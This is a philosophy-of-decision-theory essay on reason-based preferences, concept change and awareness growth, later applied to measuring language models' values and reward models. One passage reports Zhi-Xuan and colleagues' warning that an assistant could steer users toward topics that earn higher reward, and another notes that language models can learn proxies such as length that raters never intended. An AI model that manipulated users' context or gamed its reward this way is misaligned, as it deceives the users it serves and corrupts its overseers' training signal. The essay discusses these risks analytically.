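Dietrich and List think the economist would do better to say that the agent has stable preferences over the alternatives as she perceives them. They call this a "double ontology", because the agent's alternatives may differ from the modeller's. Before the fan acquires her concept, she perceives both sharp routines as {sharp}. Afterwards, she perceives one as {sharp} and the other as {sharp, punches down}. On this description, her preferences haven't changed, but she now distinguishes two kinds of sharp routine where she used to see one.

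Her preferences over the routines are then derived, since they rest on other preferences and on how she perceives the routines. A new concept can change what someone fundamentally wants if we regard the weighing relation as something other than a preference, but not if we regard it as a preference over perceived alternatives, because she then had the fundamental preference before she acquired the concept.

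New concepts pose a harder problem for the double ontology than caffè lattes and flat whites did. Before the fan had the concept of punching down, she could not perceive any routine as {punches down} or as {sharp, punches down}. Yet on that view, she already had a stable preference for the first over the second.

### Does the weighing relation explain the new preference?

The original version of the model has the same problem. If an agent's weighing relation stays the same when she acquires a concept, it must already rank combinations of properties that include the one the concept describes. A ten-year-old's weighing relation would have to cover tax efficiency, irony and every other property that will ever matter to her.

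This is very awkward for the cognitivist, who thinks that the weighing relation consists of judgements about which combinations are better. The fan could not have judged that cruelty is worse in a sharp routine than in a flat one if she had no concept of that kind of cruelty. It is easier to attribute a disposition to her, because things can have dispositions they have never shown, as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

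But a disposition to dislike punching down explains as little as the disposition to prefer healthy cakes did. Suppose the fan and a friend have exactly the same preferences until the day they both learn the concept. The friend thinks punching down makes no difference to comedy and keeps ranking the routines by how sharp they are. According to the model, their weighing relations differed all along, although none of their earlier preferences could have shown it.

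Dietrich and List's axioms allow many such differences. There are 75 ways to rank the four routines. The fan used to prefer sharp routines to flat ones, so Axiom 2 requires her to still prefer the sharp harmless routine to the flat harmless one, which leaves 31 rankings. Axiom 3 would leave seven: three in which punching down counts against a routine, three in which it counts in its favour and one in which it doesn't matter. We can predict from the axioms which of her old preferences will survive, but not whether she will like or dislike punching down.

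The weighing relation explains more once the agent is using the concept. Bradley (2022) agrees that preferences for properties often explain preferences for fully described outcomes. He wants the pear in front of him because he prefers sweet fruit and believes that this pear is sweet. The explanation is informative because his preference for sweetness also applies to peaches and to pears he hasn't seen. Similarly, the fan may go on to dislike cartoons and newspaper columns that punch down. A single entry in her weighing relation accounts for all these preferences. It merely records the first, but it helps to explain the later ones, which we could have predicted from the first.

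One could also deny that the whole weighing relation exists in advance. Dietrich and List remark in passing that an agent forms preferences partly by "taking on a weighing relation in the first place". Perhaps she takes on a further part of it with each new concept and keeps the parts she already had. This seems more realistic for people, and it suits the cognitivist, who can say that the fan forms a new judgement when she becomes able to. But then a new concept changes both what is salient and the weighing relation, and only the old part of the relation is stable.

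Agents can have some attitudes to unfamiliar concepts before they acquire them. Karni and Vierø (2016) model decision makers who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. Their theory assigns a utility to these unknown consequences, and the agent's current choices reflect this attitude. For example, a traveller may avoid an unfamiliar cuisine because she expects unknown flavours to be bad. But her attitude is to the unknown in general, so we can't use it to predict which of two new flavours she will prefer after trying both.

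### More specific concepts

New concepts are often more specific versions of old ones, as when someone who has the concept of wine learns to pick out Bordeaux. No dinner can include Bordeaux without including wine, so weak independence fails. Dietrich and List's second theorem then no longer guarantees a transitive weighing relation.

This can make a real difference, as an example of our own shows. A diner can choose Bordeaux, another wine or no wine, and Roquefort, another cheese or no cheese. All nine dinners are available. Any subset of the four properties Bordeaux, wine, Roquefort and cheese can be salient. She prefers dinners with more salient properties and is indifferent between dinners with the same number, except that she ranks dinners with just one salient property as follows.

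| Salient properties | Preference between dinners with one salient property each | Weighing relation |
|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux, Roquefort | Bordeaux over Roquefort | {Bordeaux} > {Roquefort} |
| Roquefort, wine | Roquefort over wine | {Roquefort} > {wine} |
| Wine, cheese | Wine over cheese | {wine} > {cheese} |
| Cheese, Bordeaux | Cheese over Bordeaux | {cheese} > {Bordeaux} |

Her weighing relation is cyclic, so no weighing function can represent it. But her preferences are transitive in every motivational state, because at most one of these four comparisons arises in any state. {Bordeaux} and {wine} never arise in the same state, since a Bordeaux has two salient properties whenever both Bordeaux and wine are salient. The same is true of {Roquefort} and {cheese}. Because a single weighing relation generates all her preferences, she satisfies both axioms.

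We removed the car buyer's cycle by adding cars with just one of the three properties. We can't do that here, because no option can be a Bordeaux without also being a wine.

It does help to assume that a general property is salient whenever a more specific one is. Then {Bordeaux} and {Roquefort} never occur alone, and only {wine} and {cheese} are left to compare. For every combination that can still occur, some dinner has exactly those properties out of the four, so her ranking of the dinners when all four are salient gives a transitive weighing relation for every state.

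The assumption is reasonable if a property is salient when the agent has the concept of it, since it is hard to see how someone could have the concept of Bordeaux but not of wine. It is less safe if a property is salient only when the agent attends to it. A collector may scan a menu for Bordeaux without thinking about whether she wants wine with her meal.

### When one concept gives way to two

Sometimes new concepts replace an old one. Suppose the cake buyer comes to think that "healthy" is too vague and starts to respond to whether a cake is low in sugar and high in fibre. Her motivational state used to contain only the property of being healthy, and she preferred healthy cakes. Now it contains the properties of being low in sugar and being high in fibre instead.

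The axioms allow any ranking of the four combinations of low sugar and high fibre, although one would expect the agent to value at least one of the two properties. Axiom 2 connects two states only if one contains the other, and neither her old state nor her new one contains the other. The only state that both contain is the empty one, in which all cakes tie, so connecting them through it does not restrict her new ranking. She may now rank cakes that are both low in sugar and high in fibre below all others, even if those are exactly the cakes she used to call healthy.

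Keeping the old concept alongside the new ones doesn't help much. Suppose being healthy, low in sugar and high in fibre are all now salient. Axiom 2 then preserves her old preference only between cakes that are neither low in sugar nor high in fibre. If a cake needs at least one of these properties to count as healthy, neither cake is healthy, and the axiom preserves only her indifference between them. If a cake can be healthy in some other way, such as being full of vitamins, she must still prefer it to an unhealthy one.

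Whether we call this a change of concept also depends on what counts as a property. Suppose the low-sugar cakes are exactly the healthy ones. If properties are sets of alternatives, "low in sugar" and "healthy" name the same property, which keeps its place in the weighing relation. If properties are labels, the two need not be the same property, and "low in sugar" need not have the place that "healthy" had.

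### Carrying old values over to new concepts

Bradley's decision theory is meant for agents who aren't aware of every relevant possibility, and he doesn't think that rationality requires them to be. Under his conservative rule for growing awareness, if a new concept only divides possibilities the agent already recognised, she has no reason to change her attitudes to the undivided ones. If a healthy cake had a desirability of 3, and the cake buyer now thinks that 60% of healthy cakes are low in sugar and the other 40% are high in fibre, then by the averaging rule the desirabilities a and b of the two kinds must satisfy 0.6a + 0.4b = 3. They could be 5 and 0, for example, or 1 and 6. Unlike the axioms, Bradley's rule requires the new values to average to the old one, though she may otherwise choose them freely.

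The comedy fan breaks this rule. Her weights might be 4 for a sharp harmless routine, 0 for a flat harmless one, −1 for a flat cruel one and −8 for a sharp cruel one. If she doesn't know which routine she will see, and half of each kind punch down, a sharp routine is now worth (4 − 8)/2 = −2 and a flat one (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5. She now prefers the flat routine, although she used to prefer the sharp one. Bradley can describe this as a growth in awareness that leaves her old attitudes unchanged, followed by a desire-driven change. The distinction is useful, but the first step may give her a reason for the second. She would probably say that she had liked sharp routines because she had overlooked something about them, which she noticed once she had the concept.

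Reverse Bayesianism, the corresponding rule for beliefs, also faces problems. It requires an agent to keep the ratios between her old probabilities when she becomes aware of something new. *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani 2020) gives two counterexamples. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, the tenant. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. If the ratios between the probabilities of "the landlord", "Bob" and "a tenant" all stay the same, the probability that the second tenant is singing must be zero.

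It seems natural to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely and to make "a tenant" more likely than before. But suppose you are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you think tails always shows a lion. You then realise that some coins show Stonehenge instead. This case has the same structure, but here heads and tails should stay equally likely and the lion should become less likely. Mahtani argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right answer in every case, and that we need to consider the agent's dispositional attitudes to propositions she is not yet aware of.

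When people learn to distinguish two properties they had treated as one, their old preference could carry over to either. Suppose two people have always treated "healthy" and "low in sugar" as the same thing, until they learn that a high-fibre cake can be healthy without being low in sugar. One of them was worried about her teeth, so she should still prefer cakes that are low in sugar. The other wanted to live longer, so she should now prefer cakes that are healthy, whether or not they are low in sugar. The two may have ranked every cake they knew about in the same way. To work out what each should prefer now, we have to know the reasons for her old preference.

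Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2012), who pioneered reverse Bayesianism, make a more limited assumption about preferences, that the agent's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts she is considering. Discovering new acts therefore doesn't change that ranking. This assumption is close to Axiom 2*, which preserves preferences between prospects that give the new properties probability zero. It doesn't cover the case in which an outcome she already knew turns out to have a property she had never thought of. Pettigrew (2022) concludes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that, even for beliefs alone, growing awareness constrains our response considerably less than new evidence does.

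*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) proposes a rule that does determine the new values. It considers an artificial agent that has a utility function over the states of one model of the world and then replaces the model. The agent looks for a correspondence between old and new states that preserves, as nearly as possible, how actions lead from one state to another. A new state may correspond to several old ones with different probabilities, and its utility is the average of theirs, weighted by those probabilities. If a low-sugar, low-fibre cake corresponds with equal probability to "healthy", worth 3, and "unhealthy", worth 0, its utility is 1.5. The rule supplies a default value where Dietrich and List's axioms allow any value and Bradley's rule fixes only an average. But because every new utility is an average of old ones, no new state can be worse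 than the worst old one. If the fan had previously known only sharp routines worth 4 and flat ones worth 0, de Blanc's rule could never give a cruel routine a value of −8.

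## Describing an AI system's values by properties and weights

De Blanc's rule applies to an agent with an explicit utility function, but the large language models behind today's chat assistants have none that anyone can look up. They learn from huge amounts of text and from feedback on their answers, and researchers have to infer what they favour from what they say and do. In Dietrich and List's terms, a description of a system's values would contain the properties it responds to, their weights, and a motivation function that specifies when each property is salient. A preference, in this sense, is only a disposition to choose one thing over another, so a system could have preferences without being conscious.

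Suppose an assistant that comments on people's writing gives a weight of 2 to pointing out the worst fault in a text and a weight of 3 to sparing the writer's feelings, but feelings are salient only if the writer has said something personal. When someone sends a business report, a frank reply scores 2 and a gentle one that leaves out the fault scores 0, so the assistant is frank. When someone sends her first short story and says she is nervous, the frank reply still scores 2 but the gentle one scores 3, so the assistant leaves out the fault. We could then predict what it would do with a nervous student's grant application, even if it had never seen one.

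A developer could make the assistant franker in two ways. Lowering the weight of feelings to 1 would make it frank with everyone. Changing the rule for salience could make it frank about grant applications but still gentle about short stories.

Such a description is useful only if it meets three conditions:

- *Identifiable properties.* We can tell which options have each property, and the system distinguishes them from the options that don't.
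- *Predictable salience.* We can tell from the context which properties are salient, before we see what the system chooses.
- *Stable weights.* A property that is salient in two contexts has the same weight in both.

We can't test these conditions entirely separately. If we're allowed to decide after each choice which properties were salient, we can explain almost any behavior without changing the weights. And as with Coco and the fruit, choices alone can't show whether different properties became salient or the same properties, including some about the context, were salient throughout.

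### Reasons in existing AI research

Nobody appears to have fitted Dietrich and List's model to an AI system, so for now the connection is an analogy. The analogy is quite close if Schwarz is right that their model is multi-attribute utility theory with a varying list of attributes. In that case, researchers who estimate how much each feature of an option contributes to a system's choices are already estimating something like additive weights, though without a rule for which features are salient.

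*A Computationally Grounded Framework for Cognitive Attitudes* (de Lima, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) is less closely connected to Bradley's work. It presents a logic in which an agent desires something if the agent believes it brings a reward. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that reducing desires to beliefs in this way is a problem because the two should be able to change independently. De Lima and colleagues cite a 2009 paper in which Bradley and List show that evaluative beliefs can avoid the problem if they are suitably separate from other beliefs. They leave for later work the question of whether their own logic meets similar conditions, and they don't study what any actual system values.

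In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) take an approach closer to the theory of reason-based preferences, although they cite neither Dietrich and List nor Richard Bradley. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that learns only which options people prefer won't learn how to extend those preferences to new options. They propose a three-stage model of human decisions in which a person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines the evaluations into a ranking as far as she can, and then decides.

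The first two stages resemble finding an option's properties and weighing them. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let context affect how people trade one value off against another, whereas Dietrich and List keep the trade-offs fixed and let context determine which properties count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow that some values can't be combined, so some options can't be ranked against each other.

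They also doubt that we can treat values as observable features. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, we have to work out what the other person is trying to do. Dietrich and List's model could include helpfulness as a relational property, but that wouldn't make it easier to identify.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an AI design with something like a motivation function. Developers would train a separate reward model (a program that scores behaviour) for each value. The context, such as a mode the user selects, would then set each value's weight.

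They warn that this could give the system an incentive to manipulate its context. Suppose an assistant can score at most 5 for each reply about trivia and at most 2 for each about tax. If it maximises its total score over ten replies, it can get 50 by steering the user towards trivia but only 20 by helping with tax. They suggest giving the system a complete ranking of what it can do within a given sequence of contexts, but no ranking of one sequence against another. They admit it is unclear how to build this at scale.

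Dietrich and List's weighing relation can leave some combinations of properties unranked against each other, but a weighing function can't, since it assigns every combination a number. These numbers make a system manipulative only if it adds them up across contexts and acts on the total.

### Building reasons into an agent

Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, build reasons into an artificial agent. The agent learns by trial and error to deliver packages quickly across a narrow bridge in a simple simulated world, where people wander about and sometimes fall into the water. Two rules require it to wait if someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning. When the agent can't follow both rules, it follows the one with higher priority. It then discards every action that conflicts with this rule and chooses among the rest.

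When rules conflict, an agent that has not yet learned any priorities picks one at random. Suppose it waits at the bridge while someone drowns. A judge tells it that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was drowning. The agent then ranks the rescue rule above the rule it had followed.

The three conditions largely hold here because of how the system is designed. The designers supply the labels the agent uses to recognize when someone is drowning, a rule applies exactly when its label does, and the priorities stay the same until the judge corrects them. But these reasons are normative, meaning they concern what the agent ought to do, and they don't include the reward for fast delivery, which also motivates the agent. Baum and colleagues build on the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons, not on Dietrich and List, and leave the evaluation of their approach to future work. *Integrating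 Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) develops the approach further, also using Horty's logic.

The learning rule seems too coarse in one way. After a correction, the agent ranks the neglected rule above every rule it was following at the time, even those that didn't conflict with it. If the agent was also following a rule to call for help when someone is injured, it would now rank rescuing above calling for help, although the judge never compared the two.

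### Raters, reward models and language models

In a common method of training language models, human raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts the raters' judgements. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. We could describe the raters, the reward model and the language model each by properties and weights, and the three descriptions might differ.

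If the raters care only about accuracy, but the accurate answers they see are usually longer, the reward model may give some weight to length. The language model may then learn to write at length, or learn something else that happened to earn high scores in training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore warn against mistaking a reward model for a language model's own values.

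*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (October 2026) tests whether people who say an attribute of an answer matters to them also give it more weight when they rate answers. The researchers use a measurable feature of the text as a proxy for each of seven attributes. They also examine whether each person's weights are stable and whether a short history of ratings is enough to recover them.

A weak match between stated priorities and ratings could mean that people have little insight into what they reward, or that the stand-ins measure the wrong things. Under Dietrich and List's model, salience could also explain it. A survey that names an attribute draws attention to it, but the same person may not think of it while reading an answer.

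A reward model is different because its weights are numbers inside a program, and we need to find out which properties they correspond to. *From Weights to Words* (2026) aims to express in plain language what a preference model has inferred. It prompts a language model for reasons to favour either side of a comparison, and each reason must be a short, general preference. A general reason also covers new cases, as Bradley's preference for sweet fruit does. But some versions of the prompt call for reasons grounded in personal values or detailed personas, so the list of properties may depend on which version is used.

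The weights a reward model learns may not be stable across settings either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge something specific, such as how well an answer follows the user's instructions. They think a reward model trained on such judgements may be a reasonable guide in that setting but is unlikely to generalise beyond it.

### Rankings of whole outcomes

To study language models' own preferences, Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then fitted a utility to each outcome with a mean μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

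Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time.

In the largest language models, the probability that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples. This is good evidence that large language models' choices follow something close to a single ranking, at least when they only have to say which outcome they prefer.

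The fit is not yet evidence for any of the three conditions. It uses two numbers for each of the 500 outcomes, so we can't use it to predict how the system would value another outcome. We could predict that from weights on properties if we knew what the properties were.

### Weights on features of questions

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to estimating such weights. The researchers tested 20 language models from 10 providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices would have consequences. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from the website Quora.

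The researchers described 514 questions by 15 features, each with levels such as low, medium and high, for a total of 48 levels. They estimated how much each level changes the chance that a language model picks a question, holding the other features constant. One level of each feature serves as the baseline, so this method needs 33 numbers instead of 514. The researchers express the effects on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The table converts four of these effects, averaged across the language models, into probabilities.

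| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of picking it over a baseline question |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| Answering carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| The asker would probably not welcome an honest answer | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

If the effects are additive, we can predict how often a model will choose an option that combines them. A question that allows a very helpful but unwelcome answer scores 204 − 310 = −106, so a typical language model in the study should pick it over a baseline question about 35% of the time.

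The features were hard to identify. Wang and colleagues had the 20 language models label the questions, and the models agreed only moderately, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement on individual features ranged from 0.30 to 0.82. The main results use each model's own labels, which fits Dietrich and List's idea that an agent's preferences concern the alternatives as it perceives them. When the researchers used the most common label instead, the resulting scores correlated with the originals at only 0.64, so we can't apply the weights from one set of labels to another.

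A feature may also seem to matter only because it accompanies something else that does, like the red cup in Schwarz's example of coffee and tea. The researchers partly addressed this by writing extra questions to cover combinations of features that were rare among the real questions. But as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, an unlabeled feature could still cause some of the effects.

Another way to choose the properties is to take them from a theory of human behaviour. *Using cognitive models to reveal value* (2025) studies what language models value using a model of polite speech, in which speakers trade off competing aims such as telling the truth and being kind. This approach gives a short list of properties with clear meanings, but it would miss anything language models respond to that has no counterpart in the theory.

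### Do the weights carry over to other contexts?

Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments casts doubt on additive weights. Each language model made 900 choices between a shorter version of a task and a longer one with twice as many items. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as writing metaphors. Most models were more likely to choose the shorter version when the task was tedious, even when the amount of text they had to produce was the same.

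If tedium and length had additive weights, this wouldn't happen. Both versions of a sorting task are tedious, so tedium would add the same amount to each and cancel out. We could fix the description by giving a separate weight to the amount of tedious work, as we did with sweetness in healthy cakes. But we would have to know in advance which features interact.

Other results suggest that some preferences do carry over. The researchers first let language models write whatever they liked, then used an AI pipeline to write questions that would call for similar answers. Nearly all the models preferred these "leisure" questions to every kind of question from real people. What a model writes when left alone therefore seems to predict what it chooses. But the models may simply have preferred the leisure questions because they were better written, since models also tend to prefer well-written questions.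 Rewriting the human questions to the same standard could help rule this out.

Preferences about work are harder to connect across experiments. In a third experiment, the language models chose between tasks from different occupations and preferred professional, scientific and technical work, which includes coding. Among the Quora questions, they preferred explaining concepts to troubleshooting, even though troubleshooting is closer to coding. Technical work may have a different weight in each setting, other properties may be salient, or the two sets of tasks may differ in ways the labels don't capture. We can't tell, because the experiments used different options.

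When the language models had "free time" to write, 84% of their essays were contemplative, regardless of which model wrote them. Once they had tools such as web search, they chose different activities. For instance, Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns and GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The tools changed what the models could do, so we can't infer from this that they also changed what was salient.

Wang and colleagues also describe several studies that compare what language models say with what they do. Huang and others (2026) found that different language models state almost the same values but often don't act on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use language models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. If the weights implied by a language model's statements don't predict its actions, either the model weighs properties differently when it acts or its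 statements never reflected its weights.

### Preferences that depend on how we ask

A more basic objection is that the question itself partly produces the preferences researchers elicit. Many language models, for example, favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. Wang and colleagues count this bias as strong if it is at least 200 Elo points, enough for an otherwise indifferent model to pick one position about 76% of the time. Leaving out the models with a strong bias reduced their sample from 20 models to 14 for the Quora questions and to 13 for the occupational tasks.

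Position bias also affects one of their main findings, that more capable language models have more coherent preferences. Across all 20 models, the correlation between capability and preference cycles among the Quora questions is −0.67. Without the strongly biased models it is −0.60, and the rank correlation weakens from −0.65 to −0.43 and is no longer statistically significant. For the occupational tasks, the correlation without those models is −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore be a decline in position bias.

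One response is to correct for the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Wang and colleagues randomised the order, estimated each language model's bias and removed it from the scores. This is sensible if we want to measure the language model's preferences between the options themselves. It is less helpful for predicting what the language model will do, since in practice one option usually comes first.

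Combining answers can also hide the effect of context. Suppose a language model chooses x over y in 75% of trials, with x listed first in half of them. It may choose x 75% of the time in either order, or it may always choose x when x comes first and choose at random when x comes second. The order affects the choice only in the second case, but the overall average is the same in both.

People's answers shift too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people view a medical treatment more favourably when told how many patients survive than when told how many die. Their stated preferences also depend on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Since people still have values, sensitivity to wording alone doesn't show that an agent has none. This doesn't show that language models are as stable as people, and Wang and colleagues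 did not run their experiments on people for comparison.

The other response is to treat the shifts as changes in salience. A new wording may draw the system's attention to a different property, as the label "80% fat-free" did for the shopper. This might be true of some shifts, but it doesn't seem right for position bias. A language model that favours the first option is better described as giving weight to the relational property of coming first. Wang and colleagues' method in effect estimates this weight.

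They argue that it shouldn't matter whether preference cycles come from position bias or from an inconsistent utility function, because the choices are incoherent either way. But the difference matters a great deal for predicting choices. If a system gives a fixed weight to an option being listed first, we can predict exactly how it will respond when we swap the options.

### Telling a change of salience from noise

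A language model's answers vary by chance because it usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, observe that when a language model has to answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), its rule for picking one is exactly the conditional logit model that economists use to study choices. The scores it assigns to the possible answers serve as utilities. If we can read these scores directly, we don't need to estimate them from repeated answers, and a change in the scores after a change in wording can't be due to random sampling.

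The scores could still contain noise in another sense, if they respond to wording in ways that follow no pattern. Buchanan and Foster distinguish having coherent preferences about economic content from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features, and a system could have such preferences and still be affected by those features. They leave open whether the preferences they measure persist when a language model deliberates before answering.

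Changes in salience should follow a pattern. Using the effects of +204 for a very helpful answer and −310 for an unwelcome one, we can compare three questions with a baseline that has neither feature. The table shows how often a language model should pick each question before we change the wording, and what should happen under three hypotheses about the change.

| Question | Before | Unwelcomeness is no longer salient | All effects are half as large | The baseline question moves from first to second place |
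|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and unwelcome | 35% | 76% | 42% | Higher |
| Helpful only | 76% | 76% | 64% | Higher |
| Unwelcome only | 14% | 50% | 29% | Higher |

If unwelcomeness stops being salient, the choice that doesn't involve it stays the same, as Axiom 2 requires, and a question that is merely unwelcome ties with the baseline. If the answers only become noisier, all three figures move towards 50% without crossing it. A position effect raises all three figures, and it raises them by the same number of Elo points if coming first has a fixed weight.

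One such pattern could be a coincidence, so we should also check that it recurs with new questions and with other wordings that should have the same effect. The pattern would be more convincing if we had predicted it. For instance, we might predict that mentioning the asker's feelings makes unwelcomeness salient, and test this on questions we didn't use to estimate the weights.

We also need to distinguish a change in salience from a change in weight. A property with a stable weight has its full effect when it is salient and none when it isn't, so estimates of its effect from many contexts should cluster around two values, one of them zero. If many estimates fall between those values, the weight probably varies.

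*Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) describes artificial agents for which we know the rule. One simple agent gives its energy supply a weight of 0.90 when energy is low and 0.10 otherwise, and gives achievement a weight of 0.05 when energy is low and 0.85 otherwise. Achievement still counts for something when energy is low, because its weight never falls to zero, though the change resembles a switch in salience. Another agent learns its own rule, survives longer, and doesn't just alternate between a few fixed settings. A list of salient properties would be at best a rough summary of what an agent like this values.

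Clusters can also be hard to see in averages. If a language model picks the helpful but unwelcome question 35% of the time when unwelcomeness is salient and 76% of the time when it isn't, and unwelcomeness is salient in a random half of conversations, the average will be about 56%, which looks like the result of a single intermediate weight. We could ask for several choices in each conversation and see whether the ones that ignore unwelcomeness tend to occur together, though earlier answers may influence later ones.

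We can also look for evidence inside an AI system. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) notes that researchers can change a language model's behaviour by intervening on its internal representations. If suppressing a representation of unwelcomeness changed the system's choices under one wording but not another, that would be direct evidence that unwelcomeness was salient only under the first. Finding the representation would not be enough, since a system may represent a property that doesn't affect its choices, just as Coco may have noticed which fruit was biggest.
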